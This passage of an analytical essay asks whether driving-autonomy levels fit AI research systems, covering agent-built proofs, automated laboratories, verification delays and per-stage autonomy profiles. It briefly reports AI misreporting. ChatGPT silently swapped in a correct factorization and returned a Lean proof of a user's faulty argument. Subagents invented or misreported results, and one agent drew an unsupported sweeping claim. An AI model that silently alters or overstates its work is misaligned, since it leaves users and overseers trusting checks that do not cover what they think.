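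OpenAI's researchers chose the question more than once. They started with a list, then put their resources into one problem after seeing the Euler result. Krenn and Champion list competition near an expected breakthrough as one of scientists' motivations, and they ask how it could be recreated in machines. In this case the motivation came from the people, who began the whole effort because of a rumour about rivals.

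People can also keep control of the approach, as in work on another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he steered the work towards a simpler version he already understood, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then supplied key steps.

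### Did the agents reach their goal?

The answer depends on how success is defined. After the agents finished, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took 17 hours to produce and verify a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. This is strong evidence, but Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem.

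The Lean code and OpenAI's written paper also contain different proofs, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One step concerns how smooth an input function must be to guarantee a smooth output. OpenAI's paper claims that bounding *m* derivatives of the output takes *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

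The same paper gives a school-level example of how this can happen. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean's check therefore provided no evidence that the user's argument was correct.

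Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In early December 2026, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, said people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution as confidently as the Riemann proof. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The rules would in any case require publication in a refereed journal and two years of scrutiny, as the Estonian radio commentator Kristjan Port points out in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. The theorem is thus very probably true, but the written proof still needs independent checking.

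The agents have very probably succeeded if the goal was to prove version C, but not yet if it was for mathematicians to understand why the equations break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said the 166-page manuscript had taught them very little. The wording of the question mattered too. Version C allows an outside force, and someone free to choose the question might well have preferred to ask whether a singularity can form without one, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed such a singularity, but nobody outside their team had reported confirming the claim by late that month.

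### A project in which people only set the direction

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project in which agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. A method's result was the share of the gap it recovered:

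(method's performance − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents proposed hypotheses, shared findings and designed every experiment. Anthropic concludes, "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." This is a narrow use of "direction-setting". If the term also covers deciding which experiments to run, the agents did a good part of it.

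People still played a considerable part, because they chose what the rubric would reward before any agent started. Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The same work would have scored lower under a rubric that rewarded transfer, and the agents might have run different experiments.

| Case | Field | Question | Success criterion | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
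| Laboratory maximising a yield | People | People | People | The machine picks the next conditions, in a form that people fixed |
| Navier–Stokes agents | People | People, from a published list | People, through the official problem statement | Mostly agents, with stepping stones and guidance from people |
| Anthropic's supervision project | People | People | People | Agents |

The cases differ only in the last column. On King's ladder, the yield laboratory belongs at Level 3, where people fix the question and the range of experiments. The agents in the other cases don't quite fit Level 3 or Level 4. They pursue subsidiary questions, as at Level 4, but within one question that people posed, as at Level 3.

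### Human scientists take goals from others too

A doctoral student often works on the supervisor's question, and the supervisor works on something that a funder will pay for. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, which someone else had posed, and nobody thinks him a less independent mathematician for it. So it seems unfair to deny a machine the top autonomy level because somebody gave it a problem.

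This objection defeats the claim that a machine isn't really doing science until it picks its own problems. But it leaves out people's ability to question or change a goal they were given. A student can tell the supervisor that the question is badly posed, and the battery group answered a different question from the one it started with. The yield laboratory cannot report that yield is the wrong thing to maximise. In OpenAI's account, the researchers decided that the agents should drop the other problems and work on Navier–Stokes.

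The objection also supports separating goals from execution. Anthropic says its junior employees typically carry out tasks that someone else specified, more experienced employees receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. In other settings, people can have one ability without the other. An excellent experimenter may spend a career on assigned problems, and a good funder may be unable to run an experiment. If goal-setting varies independently of research skill even among people, it arguably needs its own scale.

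That scale might run from sub-questions to the success criterion, then the question, and finally the field. Takahashi's ladder has a similar order, because a machine decides how to value information at Level 5 and sets its own purpose only at Level 6. This order makes the handover gradual, which is probably the best defence of keeping goals on the main ladder. But the choices can be handed over in a different order. A system told to produce any publishable result in machine learning would choose its question under somebody else's criterion. If it were told to explain a particular failure, its question would be fixed, but it might have to decide for itself what counts as an explanation.

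Ranking the quality of the goals would be harder still. Krenn and Champion say that even with thousands of rated ideas from SciMuse, they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. Programmers have built a simple form of curiosity by rewarding software for taking actions whose consequences it predicts badly, and such software has learned to play many computer games without using the game's own score. The software sets its own goals in a limited sense, but Krenn and Champion leave open whether this resembles the curiosity that leads a scientist to a good problem. For now, a goal-setting scale could record who made each choice, but not how good the choice was. The SAE levels are useful despite having the same limitation.

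### An operating domain for a robot laboratory

The other thing people decide in advance is where the system is meant to work. For a laboratory that maximises a yield, the operating domain is easy to write down. A hypothetical one might read:

- Reagents: two starting materials, five catalysts and twelve solvents, all within their shelf life.
- Instruments: a reactor rated to 120 degrees and a detector calibrated for the expected product.
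- Search space: any one catalyst in any one solvent, at 20 to 100 degrees in steps of ten, for one to ten minutes in steps of one.

This search space contains 5 × 12 × 9 × 10 = 5,400 possible experiments. The laboratory can also detect many of the ways it might leave its domain, such as an empty bottle, an overheating reactor or a reading beyond the detector's range. King wants every AI scientist system to recognise when a problem is outside its validated domain and ask for human help or independent verification. SAE requires something similar of driving features from Level 3 upwards.

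Real laboratories already have such limits. King notes that the robot scientist Eve works only with pre-configured drug-screening tests and fixed targets, and that SAMPLE, a protein-engineering laboratory, explores only search spaces its designers predefined. A buyer or safety officer could use a list of these limits much as a driver uses the statement that a feature works only on motorways.

The list will still miss things. An entry for "electrode material" would probably not have included the age of the roll that misled the battery group. Driving has surprises too, such as a mattress in the road, but the car only has to stop or go round it, without explaining it, whereas in research something nobody listed may turn out to be the discovery.

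### When the answer lies outside the search space

King argues that higher autonomy will require more than longer chains of tasks. Systems must be able to "change their own problem representations, invent new experimental actions", notice when an instrument is inadequate, and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. A problem representation is the set of variables and possible explanations that a system can work with. If the age of the electrode roll is not among the variables, searching among them will not show that it matters.

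Statisticians have a name for the difficulty. An analysis is "M-closed" if one of the models on the list is assumed to be right and "M-open" if all of them may be wrong. King considers scientific discovery generally M-open. The trouble is that the usual method of weighing models, Bayes' rule, compares them only with one another. The probability of each model after the evidence is

P(model | evidence) = P(evidence | model) × P(model) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the models listed

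Suppose the battery laboratory's software has only two explanations for the fading, water in the electrolyte and an impurity in the salt, and initially assigns them equal probability. It then records that the additive helps within the first ten cycles. The probability of this result is 1 in 1,000 if water is the cause and 1 in 100,000 if the impurity is. The software's probability for water therefore rises to 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.00001), or about 99%. Yet the result was very unlikely under both explanations, and the software's list did not include the protective film that the group later thought of.

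King's remedy is to check whether even the best model predicts the data acceptably, and to look for anomalies. These checks would show that something is missing, but not what to add. Adding it means redrawing the boundaries within which people expected the system to work. A research system that met King's requirement would routinely extend its own domain, whereas a driving feature stays within the domain its carmaker sets.

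One solution is to restrict the system's actions but let it consider any hypothesis. The operating domain would then list equipment, materials, money and forbidden actions. This seems right for safety, and staff would know what the machine is allowed to touch. But an operating domain is also meant to show where the machine works well, and such a list is less useful for that. For example, OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and run code. That describes their permitted actions reasonably well, but it would apply to almost any problem in mathematics, including all those the agents couldn't solve.

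### Can Levels 4 and 5 still be told apart?

SAE separates Level 4 from Level 5 by whether the operating domain has limits. It can do so because it uses a typically skilled driver as the standard, and most drivers can cope with most roads. Research has no equivalent typical scientist, since no chemist can also do good work in archaeology and number theory. If Level 5 required an unlimited research domain, no human scientist would reach it.

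The science ladders therefore need another dividing line, and King uses the choice of important problems. How much a system chooses at his Level 4 depends on how broad a domain people have given it. Suppose a system decides to study protective films on electrodes. If people had asked it why a certain battery fades, this is a subsidiary question. If they had asked it to improve energy storage, the same decision is closer to choosing its own research problem. If they had asked only for useful science, the same decision looks like Level 5.

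The J3016 practice of stating a domain alongside the level would help here. "Level 4, for energy storage" is a clearer claim than "Level 4" and shows readers how much of the choice people had already made. But it doesn't settle how to classify a system that invents a new concept within a narrow subject. King reserves inventing concepts for Level 5 and assigns a restricted choice of problem to Level 4, so the system would match part of each level. Takahashi's Level 4, by contrast, already lets a machine search for new forms of hypothesis within a given subject. To place the system, a reader would need to know what people asked for and whether it could change the terms of its search, and couldn't learn both from "4" or "5" alone.

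## When success can be judged and who can take over

The choice of goal matters mostly near the top of an autonomy scale, but a second argument against the driving levels concerns the middle. SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who watches the road and who responds when something goes wrong. These distinctions only make sense if a person or a machine can notice a failure in time to act.

In research, a wrong result can look like a right one for months. A scientist who supervises an automated analysis as closely as a Level 2 driver watches the road may notice nothing wrong. A scientist who waits for an alert, as at Level 3, may never receive one, and a Level 4 system can respond only to the failures it detects. Laboratories working at each of these levels could therefore publish the same mistake. Being "ready to take over" has no clear meaning for such mistakes, because there is no signal that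 someone should.

### How long an error stays hidden

Someone who takes over can prevent harm only if

detection time + response time < time until harm

A car that is 90 centimetres from the edge of its lane and drifting towards it at 30 centimetres per second will cross the line in three seconds. If the system detects the drift within half a second and corrects it within another second, the car stays in its lane. A person who needed five seconds to put down a book and take the wheel would be too late, so a Level 3 feature has to keep driving for a while after it alerts its user.

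In research, the harm usually begins when somebody relies on a wrong result, for example by building on it or spending money because of it. The time it takes to find the error varies enormously:

| Error | What reveals it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A car drifts out of its lane | A camera or the driver | Seconds at most |
| A robot laboratory fails to make the intended powder | An X-ray scan of the product | Probably about a day |
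| Software misidentifies the powder | Specialists who re-analyse the data | 40 days from publication to a detailed critique, and almost 26 months to a correction |
| Astronomers explain Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet | A better theory of gravity | 56 years |

These are individual cases rather than averages, but the differences are so large that better data would be unlikely to erase them.

The failed synthesis comes from A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its routine. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them slowly, hold them at the chosen temperature for four hours, let them cool, grind the product and scan it with X-rays for eight minutes. At 1,000 degrees, the heating and holding take about seven hours. If the target compound makes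 up half of the powder or less, the software tries another recipe.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, and only 30% produced their targets. Its software found better recipes for nine targets, six of which had not formed at all in the first attempts. When a recipe fails to produce its target, watching and fallback mean much the same as they do in a car.

At the other extreme, a mistaken theory can take decades to recognize. Urbain Le Verrier had correctly predicted Neptune from the irregular path of Uranus, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's path. Astronomers searched for it for decades. Their failure to find it raised doubts, but no one explained the irregularity satisfactorily until Einstein did so in 1915 with his theory of gravity. In 1859, Le Verrier had no sign that the reasoning that had worked for Uranus would fail for Mercury.

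### Were A-Lab's materials new?

The misidentified powders also come from A-Lab. In November 2023, its team reported that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, a 71% success rate, according to Chemistry World. The team had chosen targets that a large materials database marked as "theoretical", meaning that the main catalogue of known crystals did not list them.

A-Lab identifies its products by how they scatter X-rays, since each crystal structure produces a characteristic pattern. One program predicts which compounds are in the powder. Another adjusts a model of their structures until the calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

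Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They had posted an earlier version under almost the same title on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the A-Lab paper came out. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the team had counted as full successes, including two that had needed human help. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

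- For 18 compounds, the model fitted the measurements very poorly.
- For 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- For 24, the team had no evidence of the orderly arrangement of atoms that would have made the compound new.
- For 3, the identification was right, but the crystal catalogue already listed the compound.

The problem with orderly arrangements shows how a wrong answer can pass a check. One target was an oxide of lead, antimony and tin in which the tin and antimony atoms occupy separate, fixed positions. Chemists had known since the 1980s of a version in which these atoms mix at random. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 electrons while antimony has 51, so the two versions produce almost identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain A-Lab's measurement with the known mixed version and some tin oxide.

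A-Lab's software checked whether the data fitted the target. A chemist claiming a new material would also have to check whether the data fitted a known material just as well. A misidentified powder counted as a success, so the software moved on to the next target and nothing prompted it to alert anyone.

In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. They explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. After analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. The corrected success rate is 63%. (The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same set as the 36 in the critique.)

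The critique finds faults in 35 of 36 compounds, while the correction confirms 36 of 40. Much of the difference comes from what each side counts as success. The corrected paper accepts either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence that the powder wasn't a disordered version chemists already knew, so the same powder can meet the paper's standard and fail theirs.

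Both analyses have weaknesses. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. The A-Lab team reassessed its own work, although outside reviewers checked the new analysis. A-Lab very probably made most of the compounds in the looser sense, but the team no longer claims that it discovered dozens of materials new to science.

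People had a fallback role at A-Lab. They refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and fixed hardware faults, often without stopping the rest of the laboratory. They also analysed the data by hand when the automatic refinement fitted badly. Sometimes they suspected disorder and fitted a disordered version of the target, which still counted as a success. Leeman and colleagues found that the crystal catalogue already listed most of these disordered versions. So even when people took over part of the analysis, they still reported known compounds as new.

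Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, conceded early in the dispute that a human could do a better refinement, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. But a better refinement would not have been enough unless someone also suspected that the target had a nearly identical counterpart that was already known. Specialists from outside the project raised that possibility.

### Agents on two unpublished questions

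A-Lab's software gave no warning of the misidentifications. In a more recent experiment, AI agents received warning after warning and still did not recover.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote them, and who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues preferred these judges to ordinary peer review, which is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

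One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a certain type of model can handle. In driving terms, the agents had to invent a warning that the model was leaving its operating domain. Each project ran for six days on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with a $3,000 budget for the model and a separate one for computing.

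The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. They didn't fake results, and the main agents caught five cases in which their subagents had invented or misreported something.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1. They objected to poorly chosen data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, a lack of new contributions and writing that was very hard to understand. Within 14 hours, the detector agent had tried six approaches and given up on all of them after small tests. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from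 a few failed attempts.

Another AI agent reviewed each of the agents' drafts as a conference referee would, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never restarted with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

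The driving scheme's separation of watching from fallback is useful here because the agents could detect, at least to some degree, that something was wrong, but could not respond effectively. However, the reviewing agent may have been poor at detecting problems. It saw only bad papers, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognised the faults in them or would have rejected any paper. If it would have rejected any paper, its rejections would not help anyone decide when to take over.

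A human taking over would also have needed much more time than a driver does. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and a careful expert review of the finished work takes days. Fixing the project after that review would mean returning to the first day and repeating most of the work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own software for running agents. The new agent used more realistic data, but it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and made no new contribution. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for writing.

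Two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers plan to test newer models, which may do better. The result is good evidence that these agents failed on these questions, but weaker evidence about AI research in general.

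### The gap between proposing and trusting

In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) centre a two-year roadmap for connecting automated laboratories on the gap between what systems can propose and what people can trust, which they call the *capability-reliability gap*. They write that the hard part is now verifying a candidate discovery rather than producing one.

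They cite A-Lab as a cautionary case because its claims could be wrong even if its robots worked correctly. They also mention a compound designed by another AI model, which critics argued had the same structure as a material known for decades. As of July 2026, they knew of no system that had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it with its own physical experiments from start to finish. The systems that reasoned most independently left the experiments to people, while those that did everything themselves worked only on computers.

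Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also use the term for a second, separate difference, between how well agents answer closed questions and how well they perform open-ended research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mainly lacked ability. They couldn't produce good research, and even their AI reviewer rejected it. A-Lab's problem was trust, because its output looked successful. Better agents would reduce the problem of ability, but they might worsen the problem of trust by producing more convincing claims than anyone has time to check.

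The roadmap does not measure the gap with a single number, and it calls for funding and effort to go into verification. Still, its diagnosis explains why a system can move up a ladder that counts the duties people have handed over without producing more trustworthy results. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", and this risk grows when one laboratory builds on another's results.

### A minimal risk condition for research

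A Level 4 research system, which handles its own fallback, would need an equivalent to a driverless car stopping on the shoulder. It could stop work, withhold a claim or ask for replication.

Shutting down an overheating furnace protects the staff and equipment, and the laboratory can restart later, just as a parked car is much less dangerous than a moving one. But stopping the robots does not correct a false result that has already left the laboratory, and a wrong paper can mislead people long after its authors have turned to other work. A copy of the corrected A-Lab paper in PubMed Central still has a one-line summary crediting the laboratory with 41 novel compounds.

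Withholding a claim deals with the harm more directly. It delays the harm because nobody outside can rely on a result they haven't seen, though it doesn't help anyone find an error faster. The system could report what it tried and state that it has no conclusion. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked this option because their instructions required a paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have pushed the detector agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

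Some software can already decline in this way. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an agent for Rietveld refinement that flags cases outside its scope instead of forcing a fit. Knowing when to decline is difficult, because an agent that misses its own error has no basis for withholding the result. Withholding every result would be safe, but it would make the agent useless.

Asking for replication shortens the detection time. It can also work when the system has detected no problem, if the second test doesn't share the first one's weakness. Another X-ray scan of A-Lab's lead oxide would probably have produced the same ambiguous pattern, so a useful replication would need a different kind of measurement. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend independent measurements that the agent doesn't control before any action with serious consequences. But replication takes time and labour,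 and often requires the human specialists whose work the system was supposed to save.

In research, the closest equivalent to the driving standard's minimal risk condition is withholding a claim until it has been replicated. A car performs its fallback after it detects a problem, but a research system whose errors may stay hidden would have to treat every important result as provisional until an independent check confirmed it. The human then becomes an inspector who approves results before release, a job that no SAE level describes.

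The inspection needn't be equally strict for every action. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions. A-Lab could try again the day after a powder failed, so its software could reasonably choose the next recipe alone. Announcing a new material deserved more caution, because correcting the announcement took more than two years.

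### Research with quick checks

Some research errors do show up quickly. If an agent claims to have made a program faster, another program can time both versions. If an agent writes a mathematical proof in Lean, software can check every step. In these fields a takeover can make sense, and the driving levels fit much better.

Kirgis and colleagues list many tasks of this kind. In one, the company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, while a program measured training speed and model quality. The company reported that the agents beat its human baseline. A developer could define Levels 2 to 4 for this work fairly easily. At Level 2, a person would inspect each measurement. At Level 3, the agent would continue alone but call for help after, say, 20 failed changes in a row. At Level 4, it would recognise that it was stuck and change its strategy.

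Ferreira da Silva and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish verification, which means checking that a system carried out its procedure correctly, from validation, which means checking that the result matches physical reality. They suggest that the strongest claims for autonomous discovery come from mathematics and computing because machines can check results there. In chemistry or biology, somebody usually has to make another measurement to check a result.

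The argument from late judgement therefore applies only to research without a quick and trustworthy check. But a quick check may not cover everything people want to know. Lean verified a proof for the Navier–Stokes agents, but not the different proof in OpenAI's written paper. In Anthropic's supervision project, the agents' method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling, but it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The automatic checks may have worked as intended in both cases, but people still had to find out whether the success extended beyond what the software had tested.

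A developer could specify in the operating domain how success will be checked. People reading "Level 3, for changes to code whose speed a program can measure within an hour" would know what the system can judge for itself. Le Houx's scale for X-ray facilities already does something similar by limiting Level 3 to systems that can respond before the sample changes too much.

### Judging a trip and judging a fleet

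A second objection is that driving safety also takes a long time to judge. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and a company wants to show that its driverless cars are at least as safe. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the probability of seeing no fatal crashes in *n* million miles would be

e^(−*n*/100)

This falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need six years to cover that distance, and longer if a fatal crash occurred during that time. If people can use driving levels despite such a delay, a delay in judging research may seem no reason to reject levels there.

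The delay applies to the fleet, but the SAE levels assign duties on a single trip. A passenger who arrives safely knows that the trip went well, even though nobody yet knows how safe the fleet is. If the car leaves its lane, a driver can respond at once without fleet statistics. A scientist may lack both kinds of knowledge. A-Lab's team did not know how reliable the laboratory was overall, and it also misjudged individual powders that it had already made and measured.

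Judging a fleet also depends on judging single trips. The company can count its fatal crashes because crashes are hard to miss. A laboratory's errors have to be found before anyone can count them, and two groups of specialists who examined largely the same A-Lab results came up with very different numbers.

J3016 may partly avoid this problem, because a level records only the intended division of duties. A laboratory could name a scientist as its fallback-ready user and call itself Level 3. Staff would then know who must respond to an alarm, but the label would give outsiders little reassurance about errors that set off no alarm.

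Random audits would come closer to the kind of evidence that mileage provides for cars. Suppose a laboratory has produced 1,000 results, and independent experts thoroughly recheck 50 chosen at random. If they find five errors, the laboratory's error rate is probably around 10%, although anything from about 3% to 22% is plausible. This estimate would help others decide how far to trust the laboratory. It would also suggest that about 95 errors remain among the 950 unchecked results, but the audit would not identify which of those results to withdraw.

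## Where the human steps fall and what a single level hides

A third argument against the driving levels is that one number can't describe a project in which people and machines take turns. For example, a person picks the topic, software searches the literature, a technician grows the cells, and software analyses the measurements. A research system could choose good questions and catch its own errors and still depend on people for much of the work in between.

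People and machines also take turns in driving, but the people in the car only need to know their job at that moment. A scientific result depends on every step that led to it, so readers need the whole sequence to judge how much of a discovery a machine made.

### Who did what in the search for an eye drug

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) records such a sequence in unusual detail. The system, also called Robin, is a group of AI agents built at FutureHouse, a research organisation, to look for existing drugs that might treat a given disease. The team tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness that has few treatments.

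People told Robin which disease to study. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that engulfs and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer engulf more. It then searched about 400 papers, suggested 30 drug candidates and ranked them.

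At this point people took over and chose the top five candidates for testing. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent pieces of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads that glow in a cell's acidic digestive compartment, because those were available. Robin writes only outlines of experiments, so people also had to work out the protocol and look up a concentration for each drug. They grew the cells, let them mature for another week, added the drugs and then the beads, and measured the glow of individual cells with lasers.

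People uploaded the measurements with a prompt describing the analysis they wanted, and Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, ran it. One of the five candidates, Y-27632, looked promising, and Robin recommended an experiment to find out which genes it affected. People did the experiment and matched the raw genetic sequences to the human genome. Finch then compared the genes' activity and found a threefold rise in one that helps cells pump out cholesterol. Robin also proposed a second round of drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

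The work passed between humans and software at least seven times, and it matters who did which part. The software Finch calculated that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. The human analysis had an extra step that removed background glow, but the team describes that background as minimal, and the main text of the preprint doesn't explain the difference. Both analyses found an increase, so the drug probably has some effect in this test, but a reader who sees only the larger number should know that it came from software.

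The team's descriptions of Robin vary. The preprint claims that Robin can fully automate "the key intellectual steps" of science, but also calls it "semi-autonomous". *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) announced that *Nature* had published the work, which by then included tests in primary human cells. "End-to-end" is a fair description of Robin's contribution, which ran from the first hypothesis to the last analysis, but it is misleading if it means that people weren't needed along the way.

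### Robin's record as an autonomy profile

An autonomy profile can keep these contributions apart. Suppose each research stage gets a level from 0 to 4:

- 0: people do all of it.
- 1: the machine helps with small parts.
- 2: the machine and people each do a substantial part.
- 3: the machine does most of it, with some human preparation or correction.
- 4: the machine does it alone.

On this scale, the 2025 preprint supports roughly the following profile.

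| Stage | What people did | What Robin did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Named the disease | Narrowed it to one mechanism | 1 |
| Forming hypotheses | Nothing during the run | Proposed and ranked mechanisms and drugs | 4 |
| Designing | Chose the candidates, beads and doses, and worked out the protocol | Proposed the tests in outline | 2 |
| Running | All the bench work | Nothing | 0 |
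| Analysing | Wrote prompts and prepared the genetic data | Did the main analyses and interpreted them | 3 |
| Checking | Analysed the data independently | Repeated its own analyses to look for a consensus | 1 |
| Writing | Apparently wrote the text, and formatted figures | Produced the data figures | 1 |

Some of these levels are debatable. A strict grader might give Robin 0 for choosing the question, arguing that picking a mechanism is already part of forming a hypothesis. A generous one might give it 4 for analysing, since Finch wrote and ran its own code. But nobody could reasonably give it more than 0 for running the experiments.

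Even the 4 for forming hypotheses reflects some human judgement. Before the judge ranked anything, experts had compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and Google's Gemini model had turned their preferences into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. People therefore influenced the ranking before Robin produced it, and a profile of where people worked during a project can miss that earlier influence.

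### Why some profiles have no order

One profile is clearly higher than another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Many pairs don't meet that condition. Take only three stages, forming hypotheses, running experiments and analysing results, and compare two hypothetical systems:

- A robot laboratory has the profile (1, 4, 4). People supply nearly all the ideas, and the machine does the rest.
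- A drug finder has the profile (4, 1, 4). The machine supplies the ideas and the analysis, and people do the bench work with a little help from a pipetting robot.

The robot laboratory is higher at running experiments and the drug finder is higher at forming hypotheses. Neither is more autonomous overall until somebody decides how much each stage counts. If the weights of the three stages are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the difference between their weighted totals is

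(*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ + 4*w*₃) − (4*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 4*w*₃) = 3(*w*₂ − *w*₁)

The robot laboratory ranks above the drug finder if running experiments counts for more than forming hypotheses, and below it if running experiments counts for less. A manager who wants the laboratory to run overnight would probably choose the first weighting, and a funder looking for new ideas might choose the second, without either being wrong about what the machines do.

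The driving levels avoid this problem because their duties come in a fixed order. Three of these duties are steering and controlling speed, watching the road, and fallback. If a feature either has or lacks each one, eight combinations are possible, but SAE needs only four. A feature gets credit for watching only if it also steers and controls speed, and for fallback only if it also watches. Except at Level 1, where the driver and the feature share the first duty, a reader who knows the level can work out which of the three duties the feature has.

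Research stages don't have to be automated in a fixed order. Robin forms hypotheses but can't run physical experiments, while a yield-maximising laboratory runs experiments but can't form hypotheses. If a machine either does or doesn't do each of seven stages, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, too many for six levels to distinguish.

The number of stages also affects how often two profiles can be compared. Suppose every stage in two profiles gets a random level from 0 to 4. With three stages, the probability that one profile is at least as high as the other at every stage is 2 × 0.6³ − 0.2³, or about 42%. With seven stages, it is 2 × 0.6⁷ − 0.2⁷, or less than 6%.

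Real profiles aren't random. A better language model is likely to improve hypotheses, analysis and writing together, so one system will outrank another at every stage more often than these figures suggest. A system that does everything alone ranks first and one that does nothing ranks last, however the stages are weighted. A single ladder therefore works well at its ends but less well in the middle, where Robin and most self-driving laboratories are.

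### Maximum, minimum and mean

A ladder that gives one level to a mixed system must summarise its profile somehow. Three simple rules are to take the highest level, the lowest level or the average. They rank the same systems very differently:

| Hypothetical system | Profile | Maximum | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot laboratory | (1, 4, 4) | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Drug finder | (4, 1, 4) | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
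| All-rounder | (3, 3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Assistant | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Idea generator | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1.3 |

The idea generator ties for first place under the maximum and comes last under the other two rules. The assistant comes last under the maximum but second under the minimum, ahead of the robot laboratory. The mean gives three quite different systems the same score. Only two of the ten possible pairs have a clear order: the all-rounder beats the assistant, and the drug finder beats the idea generator. None of the rules reverses either pair, so they conflict only over pairs whose profiles have no clear order.

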